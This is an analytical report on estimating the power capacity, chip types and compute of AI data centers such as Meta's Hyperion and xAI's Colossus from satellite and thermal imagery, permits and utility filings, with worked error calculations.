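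### Buildings without visible cooling

The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans to count. Epoch AI has to estimate these sites' power from other evidence, such as backup generators and permits.

The comparisons of cooling estimates with reference values can only include sites where somebody could see and count the cooling equipment, so they don't describe accuracy across AI data centers in general. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less viable as chips draw more power in less space. If so, the method will apply to more of the new buildings, but existing ones with that design will remain hard to measure.

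Some cooling can also be hidden at a site where the rest is visible. One long hall at Fairwater has cooling units mounted on its sides, according to SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026). An analyst who counts only the large fans beside it would leave that hall out of the total.

### What heat pictures could add

Thermal images can show whether cooling equipment is removing heat, which is evidence that the chips are running. This mostly helps with estimating dates, for which counts of cooling equipment are least reliable.

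SynMax, a company that sells satellite and drone monitoring, flew a thermal drone over Fairwater on August 20, 2026. Microsoft had announced in June that the first facility was fully operational, but a commercial database still listed it as under construction. Parts of the main cooling array were clearly warm and others were close to the temperature of their surroundings, so SynMax concluded that the array was running under partial or increasing load. The database was therefore out of date, and the facility was apparently not running at full capacity. This is consistent with Microsoft's announcement, since a fully operational data center can have periods of low load.

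The flight also shows how easily a thermal image can mislead. It took place near midday under a clear sky, and the sun had warmed the roofs, concrete and idle equipment, which reduced the contrast. SynMax therefore relied on differences that sunshine would not produce, such as warm coils next to cooler fan blades. The hall with side-mounted cooling gave no strong signal. SynMax attributes this to the hall's design and doesn't take it as a sign that the hall was off, so a building that looks cool may still be full of working chips.

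The thermal images did not measure megawatts either. SynMax lists the first facility at 114 MW, less than a third of Epoch AI's 369 MW, and the flight did not show which figure is closer to the truth. To calculate the heat leaving a dry cooler, an analyst needs to know how much the air warms and how much air the fans move, but a thermal camera records only surface temperatures. Heat from cooling towers is even harder to calculate, because much of it leaves in water vapor rather than as a rise in temperature.

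Thermal images taken from orbit show much less detail. The Federation of American Scientists study suggests further research on thermal satellites and mentions HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026. Its best resolution is 3.5 m, unusually sharp for a thermal satellite. According to the study, heat from buildings and other infrastructure would probably be visible at this resolution. But one of Fairwater's 20-foot fans would span less than two pixels, so an analyst might see that a bank of coolers was warm but not which fans were running.

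Masley, a blogger, describes a study that used coarser satellite data, collected by NASA from 2004 to 2024, and found that the land surface at data centers warmed by about 2°C on average when they started operating. Masley disputes the finding. Even if the measured warming is right, replacing a field with a large roof and a parking lot can change the surface temperature before the data center starts operating. To date the start of operation, an analyst would need to compare thermal images of the finished building from before and after it started, preferably taken at night.

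## Permits and power filings, and what Meta's Louisiana campus can test

Satellite pictures show only what a company has already built. To learn about later phases, analysts use documents that builders and utilities file with governments and grid operators. Few of the numbers in these filings give the site's load, the power it will draw. Most describe generators, power plants, buildings or spending, and analysts have to infer the load from those. Although the numbers are exact, an estimate based on them isn't necessarily more reliable than one based on a count of fans.

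### What each document states

| Document | What it states | Why the load may be smaller | Why the load may be larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit for backup generators | Number, model and rating of the generators | Some units are spares or belong to later buildings | The owner may back up only part of the site |
| Air permit for gas turbines | Number and type of turbines | Some turbines are spares | The grid may supply the rest |
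| Utility's application for new plants | Capacity, cost and schedule of plants and lines | The plants may also serve other customers | Older plants or purchased power may supply the rest |
| Grid operator's load announcement | Demand the operator expects | The figure may include phases that nobody ever builds | Power plants on the site may meet some demand without the grid |
| Building permit | Number, size and position of buildings | Halls may stay empty | Later permits may add buildings |
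| Tax agreement | Promised investment and deadlines | The company may build less than it promised | The amount may leave out the chips |

Diesel generators pollute the air, so US data centers normally need an air permit for them. For example, *Stationary Source Permit to Construct and Operate*, issued by Virginia's environmental regulator (DEQ), allows Microsoft to run 139 generators in Boydton and lists the building each one belongs to. Another DEQ permit gives the generator model, so an analyst can look up its rating. If each of the 139 generators supplied 3 MW, the total would be 417 MW. They could support a load of about 350 MW if one in six were a spare.

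According to Epoch AI, backup generators can often support a data center's peak load, but their capacity is sometimes much lower, and this is increasingly common at the largest AI sites. One plausible reason is that a training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so a company may decide backing up every chip isn't worth the money.

A grid operator's announcement is the closest thing to a direct figure for a site's load. MISO, which runs the grid in Louisiana and much of the central US, reported a series of new loads in 2024, many of them large data centers. But load usually grows in steps over several years, so a figure for the finished site is a poor guide to its load in the first year.

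Building permits and tax agreements are more useful for learning a project's layout and timing. But plans can change after the paperwork is complete, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. Tax rules can also affect what an analyst sees on the ground. Louisiana exempts data centers that break ground before 2029 from sales tax for 20 years (Quartz, 2026), which gives companies a reason to start clearing land before they are ready to build.

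### Hyperion's paper trail

Hyperion is Meta's AI campus in Richland Parish, in northeast Louisiana. The first detailed public evidence of it came on October 30, 2024, when Entergy Louisiana, the local utility, applied to the state's Public Service Commission for permission to build power plants for a single large customer. Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* described plans for a 1,500 MW plant next to the site but did not identify the data center's owner. An analyst searching only for Meta's name could have missed the application because the customer was formally Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary that had approached parish officials in July, according to Power Magazine.

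In December 2024, Meta announced a $10 billion data center with over 4 million square feet of floor space (Goldman, 2026, *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size*). Land clearing began that month.

Entergy's application covered three gas plants with a total capacity of 2,262 MW, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*. This figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the data center's load. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) describes the plants as "system resources" for all of the utility's customers, so some of their output may go elsewhere. The settlement also leaves open whether Entergy will buy additional capacity to serve Meta, so the load could be higher than the three plants can supply.

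The same filing places two of the plants in Richland Parish and the third in Killona, near New Orleans, roughly 180 miles from the campus. S&P Global reported that the third plant was north of Baton Rouge, and Epoch AI calls its site "nearby". An analyst looking for power equipment around the campus would miss the Killona plant.

The actual load is secret, and the number of megawatts is blank in the public version of *Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Catherine Kunkel* (2025). Kunkel, testifying for two groups critical of the project, argued that the commission shouldn't approve the plants based on a supply agreement that wasn't final. The commission approved them anyway on August 20, 2025, according to Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*.

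The air permit is even less informative about load. According to States Newsroom's *Meta data center pollution permit doesn’t account for all its emissions* (2026), Louisiana's environmental regulator approved 31 emergency diesel generators in July 2025. Even at a generous 4 MW each, they would supply only 124 MW. Epoch AI expects the site to reach more than 2,000 MW of IT power, so treating backup capacity as load would underestimate Hyperion's power by a factor of over 16. Later permits may add generators.

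In June 2026 the regulator also approved 44 gas-fired boilers for the site. The amended permit allows 96.83 tons of nitrogen oxide and 98.94 tons of carbon monoxide a year, both just below the 100 tons at which stricter rules apply. The Sierra Club argues that these totals wrongly leave out emissions from emergency use of the generators. Either way, the totals probably reflect the 100-ton threshold more than the size of the data center. They also exclude the gas plants, for which Entergy needs separate permits.

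### From 2 GW to 5 GW

In February 2026 Goldman reported that Meta had bought about 1,400 acres next to the original 2,250. People familiar with the purchase said it happened three or four months earlier, so Meta probably owned the land by the fall of 2025. Goldman found heavy equipment and utility markings there, but the parish's records still listed the previous owner.

On March 27, Blum's *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (2026) reported an agreement for seven more plants. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Meta Demands More Energy & Entergy Plans for More Gas-Fired Power* (2026) puts their capacity at 5,200 MW and describes the expansion as a second data center, "Project Evest". The Alliance opposes the project, but S&P Global gives the same capacity. On July 13, Meta raised the planned size of Hyperion from 2 GW to 5 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's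 *Meta expands colossal Hyperion AI supercluster plans to 5GW*.

In July 2025, Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, had already said that Hyperion would reach 2 GW by 2030 and 5 GW in later years, iAfrica reported. By July 2026, Meta also had land, a power agreement and a budget for the larger site.

Meta's Louisiana campus still doesn't have all its power plants. The Louisiana Public Service Commission (PSC) plans to vote on the seven new ones on December 16, 2026. *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that opponents have asked a judge to stop the vote. If Entergy builds all ten plants, they will have a capacity of 7,462 MW, about 1.5 times the 5 GW that Meta has announced. Cooling, reserve capacity and other customers could account for the difference, but an analyst who knew only about the plants couldn't tell how much each contributes.

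Investment figures are no easier to interpret. Epoch AI's cost model assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $12 billion pays for construction and the rest for servers and networking. By that model, the $10 billion announced in December 2024 would buy about 260 MW if it covers everything, or 830 MW if it covers only construction. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, with up to $27 billion for development. If all of that is for construction, it corresponds to 2.25 GW, close to Meta's 2 GW. This is a decent cross-check, but only because Meta and Blue Owl had said what most of the money was for.

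### Did the site change, or the date?

Epoch AI has published several projections for Hyperion, and the dates differ considerably.

| Projection | First capacity in use | Later capacity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | January 2028 | 5 million H100e at completion, date unclear |
| Mid-2026 | By January 2028 | 3.7 million H100e on January 1, 2028 |
| November 2026 | End of 2028, with 2.84 million H100e | 5.24 million H100e at the end of 2029 |

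The mid-2026 capacity figure comes from Epoch AI's data on the largest sites. The accompanying text, *Largest AI Data Center*, projected that Hyperion would be complete in late 2027 or early 2028. The newest figures are in Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on November 27, 2026.

The projected final size grew by only 5% between the first and last projections. The latest projection still covers the original campus, with nine buildings, 2,064 MW of IT power and the three approved gas plants. It excludes the 5 GW expansion, so the 5 million H100e are for the 2 GW site alone. The lower figure from mid-2026 may reflect fewer buildings or less efficient chips, so the scope may have changed temporarily. The lasting change is that the date for the first capacity moved back by about a year.

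At Prometheus, Meta's campus in Ohio, by contrast, the definition of the site changed. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its researchers cut their estimate of the site's final capacity from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100e in April 2026 because they learned that some of the buildings weren't for AI.

The forecast is now later, but there is little evidence that the project has been delayed. Meta's public target in July 2025 was 2 GW by 2030, and the new forecast matches it. Entergy said in August 2025 that its plants and lines would take three to four years to build, so they would be finished between August 2028 and August 2029. The previous forecast of January 2028 was already earlier than that.

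The likely reason is that Epoch AI now bases the dates on power supply. By default, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, but it postpones the date if cooling or power equipment is missing. An image from April 19, 2026 shows finished roofs on Buildings 1 and 2, so the default assumption would have them operating by mid-September. By then, three buildings were complete and their cooling was nearly complete. Yet the current projection has no chips running until the end of 2028, when Entergy expects to finish the two power plants beside the campus. Using the power plants instead of the roofs makes the estimated start more than two years later.

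The power figure for 2028 seems to come from the same plants. Their combined capacity is 1,508 MW, and dividing that by a PUE of 1.35 gives 1,117 MW, which matches the IT power that Epoch AI projects. If Epoch AI calculated the figure this way, it implicitly assumed that the two plants supply only Hyperion and that Hyperion has no other source of power. The settlement supports neither assumption. The 2029 figure must have another basis, because 2,064 MW of IT power would require about 2,480 MW for the facility even at a peak PUE of 1.2, which is more than all three plants can provide.

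### What Hyperion can and cannot test

Hyperion can't serve as a test of chip-count estimates, because it is still under construction and Epoch AI lists its current IT power as zero. The projection of 5.24 million H100e depends on which chips Meta buys over the next three years. It works out to about 2,540 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,580 for the B200 racks at the imaginary site. If Meta filled Hyperion with B200s, its 2,064 MW would support only 3.3 million H100e.

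Epoch AI's forecasts of power and dates are public and predate any operating data, so testing them would be fair. If Epoch AI's usual error range applies to projections, Hyperion's final IT power should be between about 1,470 and 2,890 MW. But a result near 2 GW would be weak evidence of forecasting skill, since Meta had announced that figure before Epoch AI's first projection.

The dates are the better test, and they could be wrong in either direction. If Entergy buys power from elsewhere, the finished buildings might start running in 2027, making the forecast at least a year too late. If the plants fall behind schedule, the forecast could be too early. Hawkins (2026) found in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* that one of the plants is over budget, although this doesn't imply that it's late. Testifying on behalf of opponents of the expansion, Burgess (2026)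 warns in *Direct Testimony of Edward Burgess* of "significant execution risk" in the timeline for the seven additional plants.

Entergy will provide some of the ground truth. Under the settlement, it has to send the commission's staff quarterly reports on the plants' schedule and costs, and notify the commission immediately if it extends a completion date. The settlement also lists six substations for Meta's site, which can be monitored by satellite.

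However, researchers may be able to find out when Hyperion starts running without ever learning how much power it uses. *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (McEwen, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the commission voted 3–1 against a judge's recommendation to make information on jobs and power demand available through subpoenas.

### How good are forecasts of construction dates?

Companies' own dates are often too optimistic. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), the data firm Sightline Climate warned in February that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late. Up to 11 GW of that year's planned capacity showed no signs of construction, although building typically takes 12 to 18 months. Many companies make delays hard to check by not sharing their timelines, and Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*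 names Meta as one of them.

The most detailed published scorecard is SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*. SynMax sells the forecasts it evaluates, so it has a commercial interest in a good result. It checked its forecasts as of September 8, 2025, for 168 projects that IIR Energy, its business partner, expected to be online by June 30, 2026. Only 5.5 GW of the projects' combined 11 GW came online on time.

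For each project, SynMax uses satellite images to estimate an earliest, median and latest completion date. Twelve projects had reported dates before SynMax's earliest date, which amounts to a prediction that they would be late. Eleven of them were late, and the exception was a 30 MW facility. Only about half the capacity on the whole list was late, so these predictions were much more accurate than calling every project late would have been.

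The other results are weaker. SynMax reports a 79% success rate for 39 projects with dates between its earliest and median estimates. For 100 projects with dates before the median, the rate was 66%, which SynMax describes as close to the 50% expected in theory. It doesn't clearly define success for these groups or report how many projects were finished between its earliest and latest dates, which would show whether its ranges are the right width. So the scorecard is good evidence that satellite images can expose impossible schedules, but it doesn't show how many months off a typical SynMax forecast is.

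SynMax also forecasts when construction will be complete, but it scores those forecasts against the dates projects start up. It argues that the two dates are usually close. This may be true of ordinary data centers, but if Epoch AI is right, Hyperion's first buildings will be finished two years before their chips are in use.

A forecast can get total capacity nearly right from a poor list of projects. SynMax found that about 10 GW came online across the whole market by June 2026, close to the 11 GW on the original list. But 5.3 GW of the 10 GW came from projects that weren't on the list in September 2025. Delays at listed sites happened to offset the omissions, so checking only the total would have hidden both errors.

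Epoch AI hasn't published a comparable scorecard, but its revisions give some idea of how accurate its forecasts are. In November 2025 it expected Fairwater's first phase to be operational in March 2026, but it later changed the date to mid-April. It also expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of facility power in February. Its later data lists 560,000 H100e at the site in April, which corresponds to only about 670 MW if the chips and cooling were like those of the previous October. At Abilene, it moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November. The revised figures are also Epoch AI's estimates, not confirmed values, and three sites are a small sample. But all three revisions pointed to later dates, like the one at Hyperion, which suggests that its forecasts tend to be too early.

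## From megawatts to chips

An analyst who has a figure for a site's IT power can turn it into a number of chips with one division. Epoch AI uses this formula:

Chip count = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the thermal design power of a single accelerator, roughly the most heat it gives off under full load. Manufacturers usually list this figure, which is 700 watts for Nvidia's H100, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Server overhead is a server's total power divided by the power of its accelerators, so it accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the server. IT overhead accounts for switches and management computers outside the servers. These add 14% at the imaginary site, so its IT overhead is 1.14.

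For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI calculates the server overhead from data sheets. For all other chips, including Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascends, it replaces the two overheads with a single factor of 1.74, which comes from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. A chip with a design power of 1,000 watts would then need 1,740 watts of IT power.

The formula also works in reverse, from chips to power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used it that way in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* for the 85% of systems in their dataset whose owners had reported no power figure. Their combined overhead of 2.03, based on an older Nvidia server, the DGX H100, is 17% higher than Epoch AI's 1.74. They acknowledge that using one multiplier for all chips is a limitation.

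Where owners had reported a site's power, Pilz and colleagues compared that figure with their own calculation and found a correlation of 0.97. The correlation would be just as high if every calculated value were double the reported one, so it doesn't rule out a consistent error. The owners' figures were also inconsistent, since some covered only the computers and others the whole building. And the calculations started from known chips, whereas a remote observer usually has to guess the chips. The result is decent evidence that power rises with chip count as the formula assumes, but it shows little about chip counts at undisclosed sites.

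The formula uses power capacity, not consumption. For supercomputers with both figures, Pilz and colleagues found that peak power was on average 1.5 times the power drawn during a benchmark run. If the computers at a 100 MW site draw 67 MW on a typical day, using 67 MW in the formula would undercount the chips by a third.

### The same 100 megawatts with three different chips

The table fills 100 MW of IT power with H100s, with B200s (the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems) and with Huawei's Ascend 910C.

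| | H100 | B200 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip power | 700 W | 1,200 W | 800 W (assumed) |
| Combined overhead | 2.03 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| IT power per chip | 1,421 W | 2,088 W | 1,392 W |
| Chips in 100 MW | 70,400 | 47,900 | 71,800 |
| H100e per chip | 1 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| H100e in 100 MW | 70,400 | 120,000 | 54,600 |

The B200s provide 2.2 times as much computing capacity as the 910Cs from the same power, with a third fewer chips. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but knew nothing about the chips could therefore misjudge computing capacity by a factor of 2.2.

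The B200's 1,200 watts is the top setting for GPUs in a GB200 system. That setting implies 132 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GPUs, so the round figure of 100 kilowatts per rack assumed for the imaginary site was too low. At 132 kilowatts per rack, the site's 114 MW would power about 55,000 B200s instead of 72,000.

The figure for the 910C is much less certain because specifications for Chinese chips can be hard to get. Pilz and colleagues couldn't find the design power of some of them. If a 910C needs 700 watts, 100 MW would support 62,400 H100e, and at 900 watts it would support 48,500. The same power would therefore support between 1.9 and 2.5 times as many H100e with B200s.

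Using Nvidia's overhead for a Huawei system is another guess. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's system fits 72 chips in one rack. The extra connections between racks probably use more power per chip. If so, 1.74 is too low and the true number of 910Cs is smaller. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to fall further short of their theoretical performance than Nvidia's chips do, because Huawei's software is immature. H100e doesn't account for this difference.

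Compute per megawatt can also change a lot at a single site. Epoch AI's page on Google's Omaha data center lists 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power, or about 840 H100e per megawatt. For the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW, or about 2,290 per megawatt. Power would grow by a factor of 1.7 and compute by a factor of 4.5. Scaling up today's compute in proportion to the added cooling equipment would therefore miss most of the growth.

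### Inferring the chip type from purchases

When nobody has disclosed which chips a data center uses, Epoch AI infers them from its estimates of what the owner bought, assuming that chips enter use one quarter after they are sold. For a Google building that started operating in early 2026, this method gives a mix of two TPU generations, v6e and v7. At Omaha, the estimated mix includes four types of TPU from three generations.

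The assumed lag matters most when a company is switching to a new chip. If a company bought only H100s until the end of June and only B200s afterward, a 100 MW building that opened in the last quarter of the year would hold B200s (120,000 H100e) with a one-quarter lag, but H100s (70,400 H100e) with a two-quarter lag. Real transitions are more gradual, so the error would usually be smaller.

Even a perfect record of a company's chip purchases doesn't show which chips are in a particular building. If the company bought equal numbers of H100s and B200s, an analyst might assume an equal mix everywhere, or about 100,000 H100e per 100 MW. But the company would probably prefer to keep identical chips together for a large training run. One 100 MW building could then have 120,000 H100e and another 70,400, so the analyst would underestimate the first and overestimate the second. These errors mostly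 cancel in the company's total, so the method should work better for a company than for a site.

Chips improve quickly, so assuming outdated ones can cause large errors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a growth rate for chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. Pilz and colleagues found a rate of 1.34 times a year for leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and early 2025. At those rates, an analyst who assumes chips two years too old will underestimate compute by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6.

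The next chip generation may bring a bigger gain. Nvidia claims 5.4 times the performance per megawatt for Rubin, the successor to the B200's Blackwell generation, but it isn't clear how much of that would apply to peak 8-bit performance, which H100e measures. Epoch AI's projection for Hyperion implies only about twice as much H100e per megawatt as the B200 column in the table.

A newer chip can also be slower. Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has about 50% of an H100's 8-bit performance, compared with 76% for the older 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller pieces of silicon because a less advanced factory can make them with fewer defects. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, of which about 430,000 will be 910Cs. So an analyst who sees a new Huawei building can't assume that it holds Huawei's fastest chip, or only one type of chip. The effect on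 compute per megawatt depends on how much power a 950 needs.

### Is the building full?

The formula gives the number of chips a site can power. To get the number installed, the analyst has to multiply by occupancy, the share of that capacity already filled, which is hard to observe.

Satellite images can help establish that a building is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites two signs of this for two buildings in Utah: colored motion artifacts on many of the cooling fans, and cars parked at the entrances. The colors appear because many satellites record red, green and blue light at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade is in a different place in each color. The artifacts are strong evidence that the fans were turning, but they don't show how many racks were installed, because a building with 60% of its racks also needs cooling. The cars show only that people were there.

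An analyst could learn more from the fans by counting how many are spinning on each of several hot days. If a third of them never spin, the building may be partly empty, it may have spare cooling, or its chips may have been idle when the satellite passed over.

### How the errors combine

Because the errors in the calculation multiply, their logarithms add. If the errors are independent, the variances of the logarithms add too, which gives a simple rule for combining error ranges:

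(ln F)² = (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + (ln f₄)²

Here each f is the factor within which 80% of the errors in one quantity fall, and F is the same factor for the final result. The rule assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Every 80% range then extends 1.28 standard deviations in each direction, so the 1.28 cancels out.

Suppose an analyst estimates that a site has 100 MW of IT power and is full of B200s, which gives 120,000 H100e. The power factor below, 1.4, is Epoch AI's published figure. The other factors are illustrative. The 1.5 for chip type is slightly less than the gap between H100s and B200s, and the 1.15 for overhead is close to the ratio of 2.03 to 1.74.

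| Source of error | 80% factor | Logarithm | Logarithm squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1.4 | 0.336 | 0.113 |
| Chip type | 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.164 |
| Overhead | 1.15 | 0.140 | 0.020 |
| Occupancy | 1.25 | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Combined | 1.8 | 0.589 | 0.347 |

The combined factor is 1.8, so the 80% range runs from about 67,000 to 216,000 H100e. Multiplying the four factors would give 3.0, but for the estimate to be off by that much, all four errors would have to be large and in the same direction, which is unlikely if they are independent.

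Chip type contributes almost half of the total variance. If the analyst knew it for certain, the combined factor would fall from 1.8 to 1.5. A perfect measurement of power would only reduce the factor to 1.6, and perfect knowledge of the overhead would barely change it. So at a site like this, an invoice showing which chips the owner bought would narrow the estimate more than a sharper picture of the cooling equipment.

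Two of the four errors don't really follow a bell curve. Occupancy can't exceed 100%, so assuming a full building can make the estimate too high but never too low. If similar buildings are usually 85% full, the analyst should first reduce the estimate to 102,000 H100e and then apply the range. The chip type is one of a few possibilities, so it's better to report a separate estimate for each type with its probability. If B200s have a 70% chance and H100s a 30% chance, the average is 105,000 H100e, but the site would have that amount only if it held a mixture.

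### When the errors aren't independent

The rule can give too narrow a range when one mistake affects several quantities. For example, a company that plans to add chips later may install all the cooling at the start. An analyst who counts the cooling units could then overestimate both the site's power capacity and the share of it in use. If the errors in power and occupancy always move together, their logarithms add directly (0.336 + 0.223 = 0.559), and the combined factor in the example rises from 1.8 to 2.0.

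Errors can also partly cancel. A B200 needs about 1.5 times the IT power of an H100 and has 2.5 times the performance, so mistaking one for the other changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.7. Treating power per chip and performance per chip as independent errors would overstate that factor as 2.7. The example avoids this by counting chip type once, as an error in compute per megawatt.

Occupancy can cause double counting too. If the owner adds cooling only as the racks arrive, the number of cooling units already reflects how full the building is, and the analyst shouldn't discount again for empty space.

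In the worst case, someone calculated the IT power from a disclosed chip count, so dividing it by the same power per chip returns that count.

Sites can also share an error, for example if an analyst uses 1.74 for every Huawei building and the true factor is higher.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

This is relevant to the doubts Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised in late 2024 about determining chip quantity, chip type and power consumption from satellite images.

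*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes most data centers as likely easy to identify from above, though some may be hidden. It also points out that finding a data center doesn't reveal which AI models run there. The owner would have to report how the computers are used, and most data centers also do work unrelated to AI.

The Federation of American Scientists study replies that pictures still support broad estimates of capacity, which is a fairly modest claim. At Colossus 1, for example, the Memphis utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation. Another substation looked about the same size, so the study inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matches the additional power that xAI had requested. Pictures can therefore add something to a disclosure, but this inference required the utility's figure for the first substation.

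Epoch AI's practice is a stronger reply, at least on power. Heim and Pilz's doubt about power covers two different things:

- Power capacity. Cooling equipment gives a useful estimate of this when the analyst identifies it correctly. If Epoch AI's range of 1.4 is even roughly right, capacity is no longer the largest source of error, and this part of the objection has mostly been answered.
- Power consumption. Here the objection stands. Moving fans and warm equipment are evidence that a site is running, but they don't give megawatts. Heat isn't specific to AI either, as a thermal picture in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* demonstrates.

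Heim and Pilz are still right about chip type. Epoch AI infers it from purchases and disclosures, not from what is visible on the roof. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an example from an Epoch AI note on one of xAI's sites. The picture showed turbines that looked connected, but the figure of 110,000 GPUs was based partly on "earlier tweets from Elon Musk".

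A site's power capacity gives a rough chip count even without information on which of the three chips it uses. In the 100 MW example, the count ranges only from 47,900 to 71,800, a factor of 1.5, because faster chips also tend to need more power. Chips that need much less power fall well outside this range. At 350 watts and an overhead of 1.74, the same site would hold 164,000. The count is also less useful than compute, since the H100 and the 910C give nearly the same count but differ in compute by a factor of 1.3.

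Relying on what owners publish instead of on pictures can also leave much of the capacity uncounted. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which Pilz and Heim wrote with colleagues, drew on company announcements, rankings and other public reports, and estimated that its dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025. Epoch AI, which adds satellite pictures and permits, now puts the coverage of its data center database at 46%. The two figures use different definitions and dates, so pictures don't explain the whole difference, but they clearly help with sites whose owners publish little.

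*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips, from production through resale, instead of data centers. Records of this kind would identify the chip type, which is the largest source of error in the example. They wouldn't show whether a buyer had plugged the chips in, though a satellite image of spinning fans is at least some evidence that it had.

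## Colossus in Memphis: estimates against filings, utility data and public claims

Both of xAI's Memphis sites use only Nvidia chips, and Musk and SpaceX have disclosed which models. This removes what is often the largest source of error in estimates of computing capacity, so the tests here are mostly about power.

Colossus 1 is a single former Electrolux factory. SpaceX defines Colossus 2 as data centers in Memphis and in Southaven, just across the border in Mississippi. The gas turbines that power Colossus 2 are at a separate Southaven property, an old power plant site. An analyst who looked only at the Memphis part of Colossus 2 would miss some of its computing and nearly all of its power supply.

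### Several figures near 300 megawatts

Most published power figures for Colossus 1 are close to 300 MW. The Memphis utility's figure is grid supply for the whole facility, but neither Anthropic nor Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues define theirs.

SpaceX's filing makes it possible to calculate the site's server power. SpaceX gives about 130 MW of compute power for the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At Colossus 2 it gives 210 MW for 110,000 GB200s, or 1.91 kilowatts per chip. If "compute power" means server power, as Epoch AI believes, Musk's breakdown of the chips at Colossus 1 leads to the following total:

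- 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s at 1.3 kilowatts each need 260 MW.
- 30,000 GB200s at 1.91 kilowatts each need 57 MW.
- Total server power is 317 MW.
- Adding 14% for equipment outside the servers gives 361 MW of IT power.

Epoch AI lists 340 MW of IT power, which is 6% lower. But it seems to have calculated this figure from the chip count, not from the cooling equipment. Its timeline lists 139 MW for 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and exactly twice that for 200,000 in February 2025. The comparison therefore tests Epoch AI's assumptions about power per chip, which hold up well. It provides little evidence of how much an analyst could have learned from a satellite picture.

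The cooling-based range of 200 to 500 MW in the Federation of American Scientists study is closer to a test of remote sensing, but a very loose one. The range contains the 300 MW of grid supply, the 317 MW of server power, Epoch AI's 340 MW of IT power, and the 476 MW of facility power that would follow from a peak PUE of 1.4. Its geometric midpoint, 316 MW, is close to the first two figures, but the range would be correct whichever of the four quantities it refers to.

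Anthropic's chip count of "over 220,000" is a lower bound, so it is consistent with Musk's 230,000. Epoch AI calls the two figures slightly different, but the actual counts may be the same. Anthropic's power figure of "more than 300" MW is harder to interpret. It seems likelier to mean server power than IT power, though Epoch AI presumes the latter. "More than 300" is a natural description of 317 MW of server power, whereas 361 MW of IT power would probably have prompted a larger number. SpaceX presumably supplied the figure, and its capacity measure excludes cooling and power distribution losses.

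### Substations and turbines at Colossus 1

The Federation of American Scientists study estimated 150 MW for the third substation from an October 2025 picture. Its estimate started from a satellite picture that the Memphis utility had published in July 2024, which marked a northeastern substation with a capacity of 8 MW and a planned northwestern one with 150 MW.

According to the utility's May 2025 update, xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW coming through the small substation and 142 MW through the northwestern one. The planned figure for the northwestern substation was therefore 6% above what it delivered. The estimate for the third substation exactly matches xAI's request for more power.

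This result is weaker than it looks. The utility had published the request five months before the October picture, so the inference wasn't a blind prediction. A request also doesn't give the substation's maximum capacity.

Epoch AI lists 278 MW of IT power for the site in May 2025, but the grid supplied only 150 MW. If all the chips were running, gas turbines must have provided at least 128 MW plus the power for cooling. Even an exact figure for grid power would therefore have been too low, by a factor of almost two, as an estimate of the site's size.

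The evidence that xAI had 35 turbines in spring 2025, when its 2024 permits covered 15, is an aerial photograph dated March 31 from a specially commissioned flight. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, xAI had approval for 15 permanent turbines by July, and a satellite image from October 19 shows 12.

The 2024 permits are the least well documented part of this. The only turbine permit among Epoch AI's sources for the site dates from July 2025. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of the sites' power supply, also says the original permit covered 15 turbines but doesn't date it. The number of turbines matters more for estimating cluster size than whether they were legal.

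The turbine count is a bad guide to computing capacity at Colossus 1. Between spring and autumn 2025 it fell by two thirds because xAI was replacing turbines with grid power, while the number of chips rose from 200,000 to 230,000. An analyst who used turbines to measure load would have concluded that the site was shrinking.

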